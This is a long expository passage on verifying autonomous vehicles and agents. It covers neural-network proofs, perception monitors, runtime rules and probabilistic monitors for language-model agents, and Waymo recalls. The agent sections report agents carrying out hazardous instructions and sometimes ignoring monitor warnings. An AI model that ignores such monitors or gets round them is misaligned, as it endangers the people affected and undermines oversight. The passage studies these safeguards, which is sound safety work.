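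Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) were the first to verify these networks, in *Reluplex*. Verification is difficult because each neuron outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, so it has two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it outputs z. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex builds on a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some neurons temporarily break the max rule while it searches for an input that violates the property, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, once it had split about 10% of the neurons, the limits it had calculated on the neurons' values determined which case applied to each of the others.

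The team checked ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks. Of 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. Each successful proof of one property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took an average of 2.7 hours.

In 35 of the 36 counterexamples, a network rated "clear of conflict" as the worst advice although the other aircraft was far away. The team decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the property. The remaining counterexample showed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

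Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so rounding errors could have made its proofs wrong. More importantly, Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. That depends on how both aircraft move over time, while each proof covers a single piece of advice.

### Faster proofs, and errors in the tools

Newer tools mostly calculate limits on each neuron's output and split the problem when the limits are too loose. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A tool that tracks only ranges puts each neuron between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The tool then splits the input range at zero. When x is between 0 and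 1, the second neuron always outputs 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range, so the output stays below 1.5 for every allowed input.

The best tools run this kind of calculation on graphics processors and compute tighter limits than plain ranges give, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This annual contest still includes ACAS Xu as a set of 186 checks. In 2025 each check had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

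In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest with 3,618 checks on 553 networks, including a new set of 50 checks on an adaptive cruise control. A new specification language lets engineers compare several outputs of one network, for example to check that an output never falls as an input rises. The tool α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

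Verification tools can be wrong. Under the stricter of two scoring rules in 2025, three of the seven tools gave 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, which relies on sampling and does not promise sound proofs, gave 55 of them. The organisers penalise a wrong answer fifteen times as heavily as they reward a right one. They also include a set of checks in which every property is false, so a tool that claims to prove one probably has a bug.

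Some disagreements arose because computers round numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. A proof for a vehicle therefore has to account for the arithmetic of the vehicle's own computer.

### Proofs about camera images

For images, researchers usually replace the missing definition with a property called local robustness. They take one image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that small changes to its pixels do not alter the answer:

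|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i ⇒ class(x) = class(x₀)

This requires no definition of a pedestrian, but it covers only images whose pixels each differ from those of one picture by at most a small amount, δ. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than the δ in a typical proof.

The 2025 contest shows how far such proofs are from covering a driving system. Its object-detection task uses a version of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its two vision transformers, a type of network common in image recognition, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The tools have to prove that changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range does not alter the answer. Another task considers small movements of an indoor camera, such as a shift of 10 micrometres, which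 a car at 30 mph travels in less than a millionth of a second.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends as much on which input changes are permitted as on the network itself. The contest includes a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. Some of the properties to be checked for that network allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values.

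Some researchers add a second network so that the property doesn't have to be stated in terms of pixels. In one contest task, a generator network produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image. A tool can treat the two as one large network and check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for every input in a small range. The property is then stated over five input numbers, as in ACAS Xu.

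The generator acts as a structured environment model, because the proof covers only the images it can generate. If it never learned to generate an overturned lorry, the proof does not cover lorries in that position. Engineers can't easily list what the generator leaves out, whereas they can read an explicit assumption, such as that a driver never presses both pedals at once.

Driving systems trained end to end make this harder. They use a single network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a trajectory or steering commands, so there may be no variable such as "obstacle ahead" for a checker to vary. Engineers could prove that the steering command never exceeds a limit, but to prove that the car stops for obstacles, they would again need to describe obstacles in pixels or trust a generator. One contest task uses a generator to check a network that steers a taxiing aircraft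 from camera images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error. A taxiway is much simpler than a city street, and Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

Engineers therefore rely heavily on testing for perception, and a targeted search can make the tests more useful. Fremont and colleagues searched for failures in TaxiNet, another learned system for taxiing aircraft, and found that it performed poorly at certain times of day. They generated a new training set of the same size that covered times of day more evenly, and retraining on it removed the failure. The search could find this problem because someone had included time of day among the details to vary.

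### Checking perception during the drive

A monitor can detect a perception problem without a definition of a pedestrian, for example by checking whether inputs differ from the training data. Engineers run the network on its training images and record the values inside one of its later layers. During the drive, software measures how far the current values are from the recorded ones and warns if the distance is too large. If the network was trained on dry roads, heavy snow might trigger the warning.

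The network may still handle the snow well despite such a warning, and it can misclassify a familiar scene without triggering one. False alarms are a practical problem because cameras take so many images. If a camera takes ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring several flagged images in a row, as in the lane-detector example, would remove some false alarms but delay genuine warnings.

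This check resembles a monitor that detects when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain. Fremont and colleagues describe a way to derive such a monitor from the vehicle's design and models of its sensors. Their method produces a condition on the sensor readings under which the vehicle is provably safe. They consider the main challenges to be obtaining good sensor models and keeping false-alarm rates low.

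Comparing independent sensors can reveal errors in familiar scenes, as in Schirmer's monitor for drone landings. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million. But if lidar also fails in a tenth of the cases where the camera fails, perhaps because of thick fog, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. The comparison also has to use results from before the sensor data is combined, because a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar produces only a single description.

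Another option is to check whether objects move plausibly. If p(t) is an object's measured position, Δ the time between two images, v the highest speed that the object could have and e the largest measurement error, then

|p(t + Δ) − p(t)| ≤ vΔ + 2e

A pedestrian running at 8 m/s moves 0.8 metres between images taken 0.1 seconds apart. If each measured position can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the reported position should change by at most 1.2 metres. If the software reports a jump of 3 metres, it has measured a position badly or confused two people. A monitor can also warn when a nearby object disappears from the software's output although nothing has blocked the view. The monitor would need to keep its own record of positions, because perception software may discard them. Uber's software did this in Tempe whenever an object's classification changed.

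### Written rules for language-model agents

Dennis's agents choose from a fixed list of plans, so a model checker can try them all. An agent built on a language model instead works out its own steps from an instruction in ordinary language. If it can write and run programs, its possible actions have no practical limit. It may also take different steps when given the same task again.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) checks each action just before the agent carries it out, so it does not need a list of all possible actions. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model which rule it is about to break and let it plan again. Only the predefined action resembles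 the verified fallback controller in Simplex. Planning again relies on the same model that proposed the bad action.

The team tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A simulated household agent carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions in some categories without the rules, and none with them. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The results are good partly because the rules closely match the hazards in the test set. One rule, against pouring liquid onto things that should not get wet, covers 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks.

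The results for an agent that writes code are less clear. Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of 750 tests, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. The rules flagged only three of 25 programs in the category for information leaks through side effects such as timing.

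To test AgentSpec on driving, the team connected it to Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. One rule applies when the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres and sets minimum distances for following, yielding and overtaking. With rules adapted from earlier work on the same test set, the car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck. Eight scenarios are too few to estimate how the rules would perform on ordinary roads. The rules also depend on Apollo's own perception.

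Writing rules takes work, so the team also asked o1, an OpenAI model then among the best, to write them. Its rules prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios and flagged 87% of risky programs. For household tasks, the paper reports a recall of 71%, which would mean the rules missed 29% of hazards, but elsewhere it says they stopped 96%. Some rules were too crude. One banned all pouring, even for watering plants, and another made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. Newer models would probably write better rules, but they would still have to guess what people want when a requirement is vague.

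Checking a rule took about one to three milliseconds, which is negligible for agents whose tasks last many seconds. The timing of the warning is a bigger limitation. A rule about the next action can stop an agent from pouring water onto a laptop, but it may trigger too late if the danger builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

### Predicting violations from earlier runs

The same group's next system estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, first called it Pro2Guard and revised it for a conference in October 2026. It combines runtime monitoring with the probabilistic model checking described earlier:

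- Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of facts is a state.
- They record runs of the agent and count how often it moves from each state to each other state. In one example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of about 17%.
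- The model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from each state.
- During a run, the software looks at the current state and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ.

The team tested the method on Apollo in seven simulated scenarios that end in a crash or a traffic violation, and learned each model from 30 runs. The table shows how many seconds before the violation the monitor raised a warning, and how often it raised a false alarm on separate, safe runs.

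| Rule broken | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| No collision (left turn) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Stop for a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

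The monitor detected every violation in advance, but not always early enough to be useful. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run, and the team suggests running it only once every half second or second, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless. At the strictest threshold, the warnings came much earlier, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

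This is partly because the team learned the models from scenarios designed to produce violations, so the probabilities describe those scenarios and not normal traffic. In the left-turn test, the model gives even a slow car with no priority traffic or pedestrian ahead a 47% risk of collision. That leaves a 53% probability of staying safe, which always triggers a warning at θ = 0.7.

Thirty runs is also a small sample. An event that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of them, and in the driving models a step that never appeared has a probability of zero. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that a formal limit on the driving models' error would require between 185 and 1,016 runs. Even then, the limit would hold only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. Like AgentSpec, the monitor gets its facts about the road from Apollo's own perception.

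The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a description of the danger to its instructions.

| Response to a warning | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Describe the danger, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

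Stopping at θ = 0.9 prevents most unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completes only about one task in ten. Describing the danger to the agent preserves most of its usefulness. However, the agent can ignore the description, and one run in seven was still unsafe. This may be tolerable for a supervised household task, but a driverless car needs a response that works even when the model ignores the description.

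### Where the three stages blur

The proofs about ACAS Xu fit the division into stages well. Engineers check the trained network itself before deployment, much as Dennis's group checks an agent's actual code, and the result covers every input in the stated range. Retraining a network ends its guarantee, but ACAS Xu consists of 45 separate networks, so engineers can retrain one and keep their proofs about the other 44. Retraining a large driving network on a few difficult situations can change the car's behaviour in unrelated ones, so it is much harder to tell which earlier results still hold.

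ProbGuard spans several stages. It builds a model from recorded runs, analyses it with a model checker, and uses the results during operation. In the household version, calculating a probability during the run took about 430 milliseconds, so the team calculated the probabilities for all states in advance. This reduced the delay to under 50 milliseconds, because the monitor only has to determine the current state and look up its probability. If the developer replaces the language model behind the agent, the recorded runs still describe the old agent, and the probabilities may be wrong from the first step.

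Part of a language-model agent's specification also arrives after release, in the form of its user's instructions. A car's engineers know in advance that it must stop at red lights, but the developers of a household agent do not know what its owner will ask for. They can prepare general rules about stoves and liquids but cannot test every task. A runtime check can at least use the actual instruction and the proposed action.

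## The argument for checking at all three stages, and the objections

The argument for checking a vehicle at all three stages has four premises:

1. A design-time proof covers every behaviour of a model, but not what happens when the vehicle or the road departs from that model.
2. Development checks examine real code, but engineers either test chosen cases or prove only parts of the code.
3. A runtime monitor checks the real vehicle on the real road, but only in the present run and only as events occur.
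4. For each stage, there are serious failures that only that stage is likely to find in time.

If these claims are true, skipping any stage leaves a gap that the other two probably won't fill. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons in *IDDMBSE* for combining all three in their tools for ground robots: formal models quickly lose fidelity, tests cannot guarantee the absence of faults, and monitoring alone cannot constrain the design.

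The table shows what each stage can do about six kinds of failure. It assumes that the engineers have completed their proof and have time for a limited number of tests, and that every check uses only written requirements.

| Failure | Design-time proof | Development checks | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare logic error in the agent | Can find before harm | Can find before harm | Can find, perhaps too late |
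| Coding fault outside the proved part | Cannot find | Can find before harm | Can find, perhaps too late |
| Sensor that breaks in service | Cannot find | Cannot find | Can find, perhaps too late |
| Road user nobody foresaw | Cannot find | Can find, perhaps too late | Can find, perhaps too late |
| Danger that arises faster than the vehicle can react | Can find before harm | Can find before harm | Can find, perhaps too late |
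| Missing requirement | Cannot find | Cannot find | Cannot find |

The fourth premise is about what each stage is likely to find, because "can find" is true whether the chance of success is high or low. With unlimited time, testers could find any logic error, but in the earlier example with twenty inputs, 10,000 random tests had only about a 1% chance of finding a rare one.

A road test can expose the car to someone its designers did not foresee, but the first encounter may end in a crash, as it did in Tempe. A warning is useless when danger arises too quickly for the car to brake in time, but engineers who calculate the stopping distance in advance can make the car drive more slowly.

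### How well the premises hold

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, checked a handover task in three ways. The robot hands an object to a person and lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed. The model checker PRISM gave a success rate of almost 100%. In simulation, 80 of 100 attempts succeeded, and in trials with ten volunteers, 88 of 100 did.

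The model left out the possibility that the robot drops the object, and the simulator exaggerated it, with a drop rate of 20% compared with 2% in the trials. A team that relied on the model would have approved a robot that missed its target. Relying on the simulator would have led the team to put too much effort into the grip, when most of the failures in the trials came from the sensors.

Webster and colleagues then corrected both, after which the model gave 88.0% and the simulator 87.8%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the corrections used failure rates from the trials. A more useful result came from one of the 500 new simulations, in which the robot's control program crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time. If that happens once in 500 attempts, 100 trials have an 82% chance of missing it. The crash might occur only in simulation, where the computer's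 workload is different, but the trials could not rule out that it also happens on the real robot.

The best study of proofs of real code concerns computer servers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several machines and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in code that connected the proved part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although unverified systems of this kind have many protocol bugs. In one case, a server crashed because its code assumed that a single network read would always return a complete request.

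The team then built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. This supports the claim that proofs and tests find different faults, although the study covers only three research prototypes. The first premise also needs a qualification, because a proof covers every behaviour of a model only if the verification tool works, and two of the bugs could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

The third premise is slightly too strong. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) gives the example of a drone that has to return to base before its battery runs out. A monitor that checks only the current charge could warn too late, but one with a model of the battery can predict the problem while the drone still has enough charge to return. Like other predictive monitors, it relies on a model to warn earlier.

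### Could an unstructured model make monitoring unnecessary?

A proof in an unstructured model doesn't depend on assumptions about drivers, so a monitor would have none to check. Leaving the monitor out also avoids its errors, which can be dangerous.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case from 12 May 1997, when an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight instruments while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for that system.

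This is a good argument against monitors that rely on a poor indicator and trigger a drastic response. It doesn't show that an unstructured model makes monitoring unnecessary, because the proof still assumes a complete list of inputs and working sensors and brakes. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they don't know about.

Many useful properties are false in a model that allows every possible behaviour. To prove that a car is safe in traffic, engineers have to assume that other drivers will not do certain things, and a monitor can then check that assumption while the car is running.

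The objection does hold for some properties. If engineers have proved in an unstructured model that the agent never accelerates unless it believes this is safe, a monitor for the same property adds little. Ahrendt and colleagues still recommend monitoring proved properties in safety-critical systems, as a double check that could reveal a faulty verification tool.

### Could runtime checks make design proofs unnecessary?

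Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, now describes a shift from correctness at design time towards runtime assurance. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, explain that safety engineers traditionally list the hazards and design a defence against each one. They cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and many hazards are hard to predict. A monitor for a few essential properties, such as keeping a safe distance, can respond to a violation whatever its cause.

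Simplex still needs a verified fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement with a method that resembles the online verification of escape plans. A second controller, also unverified, extends each command from the main controller into a sequence that should keep the vehicle safe forever, and a decision module checks that sequence. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the last sequence that passed.

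In a simulation of 15 F-16s controlled by neural networks and crossing a circle, two aircraft collided. With the decision module added, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

Engineers have less to prove, since they no longer need a proof about either controller. But the guarantee is a theorem that requires a correct decision module, an accurate model of how the vehicle moves and a safe sequence at the start. Engineers still have to verify the module before release. A module that rejects every new sequence would also count as correct, so they need a separate argument that the vehicle will make progress.

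*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) shows what can happen when one of these assumptions fails. The team used SOTER, a programming framework for robots, to build a drone with unverified controllers, verified fallbacks and automatic switching between them. They simulated 104 hours of flight among stationary obstacles whose positions the drone knew. A fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the software had ordered the switch, but the computer had not run the fallback controller in time. If the two counts don't overlap, the protection failed in about a quarter of the cases where the drone needed it.

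Desai and colleagues expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. Engineers would have to establish that guarantee before the flight, because a monitor cannot recover time the fallback controller has already lost. The crashes also support checking during development, because simulation revealed a timing problem that the theorem's assumptions had excluded.

Engineers also have to choose the right fallback. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a car's brakes have weakened. The car could brake earlier from then on, avoid more hazardous conditions or stop, but the monitor cannot determine which is best.

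*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes two schools of thought. One is to verify the monitor and fallback heavily, and the other is to assume nothing about the fallback. Both still require some design-time work. Sifakis and Harel themselves say that engineers must develop the trusted parts from models and validate them. They also support proving parts of the vehicle correct, such as collision avoidance, on the assumption that its learned components work correctly. Runtime assurance therefore moves the proof from the driving software to a smaller set of components, which is valuable when the driving software is a large neural network.

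### Could testing and fleet data replace both?

Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to assess an entire autonomous system. Formally verifying traffic as a whole is infeasible because the number of vehicles and the ways they interact keep changing. Testing also covers perception, which proofs mostly leave out. Once a fleet is large enough, its crash record directly measures what people care about. A company such as Waymo, with more than 200 million miles of driving, could argue that this record is worth more than a proof about a simplified model.

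That argument is largely right about the performance of the whole vehicle, because neither a proof about the agent nor a monitor that raises no alarms shows how often a car will injure someone. However, a company has no record of how often its cars injure people before it releases the first ones. The RAND calculation shows how long a test fleet would take to build that record, and a software update can make earlier miles less relevant. People may also be hurt while the fleet data is being collected.

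Simulation avoids that drawback, but Sifakis and Harel reject the idea that a low risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety. Driving a million miles on an empty motorway may be less informative than driving through a hundred difficult junctions. They want engineers to use a model of the possible situations to choose what to simulate, and a runtime monitor to check each simulated run against formal properties. Good testing would therefore use methods from the other two stages.

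### When all three checks share a specification

The hardest objection is that three checks may give no more protection than one if they all use the same specification. Suppose the specification tells a robotaxi to leave the traffic lane after a minor collision but, as in the Cruise crash, nobody has allowed for a person trapped underneath. A proof and a thousand tests can confirm that the car always pulls over, and a monitor will report no violation while the car drags someone along the road. Agreement between the three checks could even increase the danger by making the engineers more confident in the design.

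Baras and colleagues present it as an advantage of their tools that the proofs, tests and monitors all trace back to one model of the requirements. Sharing a model helps keep the checks consistent when a requirement changes, but any mistake in the model also carries over to all three.

Littlewood and Rushby analyse an incident in which such a mistake defeated a separate warning system. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. A fault in that computer prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. Another device measured fuel levels independently and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers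 had failed.

The requirements for both the control system and the warning system contained the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby use the case to argue that monitoring each component against its own requirements has little benefit, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the faults are often in the requirements.

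They also give a formula that shows how much shared faults matter. Let F be the rate at which the main system fails dangerously on its own, p the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss such a failure, and M the rate of failures caused by things that both share, such as sensors. Then

rate of undetected dangerous failures ≤ M + F × p

Suppose F is one failure per 10,000 hours and p is one in a thousand, so their product is one failure per 10 million hours. If shared faults add one failure per million hours, the total is 11 per 10 million hours, and even a perfect monitor would only reduce it to 10. More work on the monitor's code therefore achieves very little once shared faults cause most failures. Littlewood and Rushby use a similar term for errors in shared requirements when they analyse two systems that can each shut down a nuclear reactor.

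### Independent specifications and incidents

Littlewood and Rushby propose taking the properties a monitor checks from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. Software requirements usually describe tasks, such as pumping fuel from one tank to another. A safety case is more likely to include conditions that must always hold, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. A monitor that checked the fuel distribution could have raised an alarm early in the A340's flight.

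Engineers could do the same for a robotaxi. One team might write "leave the lane after a minor collision" in the driving software's specification, while a second team, working backwards from injuries, writes "do not move after a collision until everyone nearby is accounted for" in the monitor's. The monitor would then flag a manoeuvre that the driving software's specification requires. Engineers might discover the conflict before release by checking the two specifications against each other.

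A second team will still miss some of the same hazards as the first. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently, because some situations are difficult for everyone. Suppose a tenth of all hazards are obscure, and each team misses 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each team then misses about 10% of hazards. Using both teams' specifications reduces that to about 6%, but it would fall to about 1% if their mistakes were independent.

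People who watch tests can notice problems that no specification mentions. Webster and colleagues saw in early simulations that their robot might drop objects, and only then wrote a check for it. In a fully automatic test campaign, the robot could have kept passing the original requirement. This is a reason to have people review some successful runs as well as the failures.

Rushby argues in *Runtime Certification* that engineers should analyse the specification and requirements as critically as a proof's other assumptions. Even careful analysis will leave some gaps that engineers discover only through incidents. Near misses are the best incidents to learn from because nobody has been hurt. A shared source of requirements also helps after an incident, because engineers can add the missing requirement once and repeat the proof and tests with it.

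Investigators can also draw too narrow a lesson from an incident. After the A340 emergency, they recommended that the low-fuel device should always be able to trigger a warning. This would have helped on that flight, but the warning would still have come only after fuel in the engines' tanks was low. A rule about fuel distribution deals with the wider problem.

### Cost, and when one stage may be enough

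Proofs need specialists and often a simplified model, and tests need simulators, tracks and vehicles. Luckcuck notes that monitors use memory, processor time and sometimes network bandwidth. Fallbacks also slow vehicles down. In one *SOTER* experiment, a drone took 10 seconds to fly a route with its fast but unsafe controller, 24 seconds with the safe one and 14 seconds when it could switch between them.

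The methods can also be hard to apply to real vehicles. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that researchers had monitored a proof's assumptions only in an example simpler than any real autonomous system. Ishii's work on Autoware has since gone further, but only in simulation.

A monitor's false alarms can outweigh its benefit. Suppose a monitor prevents one serious crash every 10 million miles but makes the car brake hard for no reason every 10,000 miles. That is 1,000 unnecessary stops for each crash prevented. If more than one in 1,000 of those stops causes an equally serious crash, the monitor makes the car more dangerous.

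One stage may be enough when failures do little harm or when a single check covers everything that matters. Tests are probably enough for a light, slow delivery robot that can't hurt anyone and can try again. A proof may be enough for a small component with a fixed list of inputs, if other checks cover the software that supplies them. For a robot in a fenced area, a simple, well-tested monitor may be enough if it detects anyone who enters and cutting the power is always safe. A driverless car on a public road fits none of these descriptions, because it can kill people, it meets situations that nobody has listed, and stopping can itself be dangerous.

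## Failures on public roads after release, and checks in service

Waymo's recalls are the fullest public record of faults that remained in driverless cars after a company's checks before release. In the United States, a recall is the formal process for correcting a safety defect, and Waymo reports each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and usually fixes defects by sending the cars new software.

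| Reported | Cars | Fault | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop arm out | All cars updated by 17 November 2025; NHTSA is now examining whether the update worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | Temporary limits on where and when the cars drive, with a permanent remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | All cars updated by 29 June 2026 |
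| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | In development; the cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Update sent before Waymo filed the recall |

News reports give different figures for the size of the November recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 cars, while a report mentioned in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, gives 3,871. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because 3,871 is exactly the figure for the June recall, which covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and the November recalls also cover the sixth.

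Waymo publishes only part of its internal verification, so the judgements below about which check could have found each fault are inferences from the filings and news reports.

### Closed freeway lanes

The first reported cases were in Phoenix in April 2026, when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about closures and respond to them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to issue a recall.

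Waymo updated its cars between 16 and 29 June and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and give remote staff more ways to help.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Events |
|---|---|---|
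| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Various or unreported | 8 |
| 9 November | Highway 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 |

On 6 November, Waymo updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The next day, according to Rivers, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

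California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban was not widely known until the DMV announced it six days later (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, and it filed the two recalls on 19 November.

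The autumn events show that the June update left a serious part of the problem unsolved. However, none of the reported events falls in the 98 days between 25 June, when freeway driving resumed, and 1 October. The update may have dealt with the kinds of closure that caused trouble in spring but not with others. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether the failure rate fell.

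### Signs, cones and a fleet that repeats its mistakes

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. A proof about the agent would not have revealed this failure, because such proofs assume that perception works. Engineers could have found it on a test track or in simulation by staging ramp closures with similar signs. A monitor that relied on the same cameras would also have missed the signs.

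Because these closures were planned, a monitor with an up-to-date list of closed roads and the car's position could have rejected any route onto a closed ramp, even if the car detected no sign. The car would still need to recognise signs and cones, because such a list goes out of date when a road crew starts early or closes an extra lane.

The Bay Area events were probably harder to prevent. Suppose the cones along a closed lane stand 30 metres apart. A car two metres wide fits through each gap, so software that treats the cones as separate obstacles can find a path between them. A monitor would have to recognise that several cones in a row form a boundary and reject trajectories that cross it. With a sensor range of 150 metres, about five cones would be within range at once, which should usually be enough to recognise the line before the car reaches it.

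Waymo says its vehicles may have entered the construction zones because the software failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation resembles the wrong priority in Dennis's example of an obstacle on a path. If the software represented "hazard ahead" and "next lane closed" as separate facts, a model checker could test the case where both are true and find the bad choice. Waymo's learned planner may have no such facts, in which case engineers would need to search for the combination in simulation.

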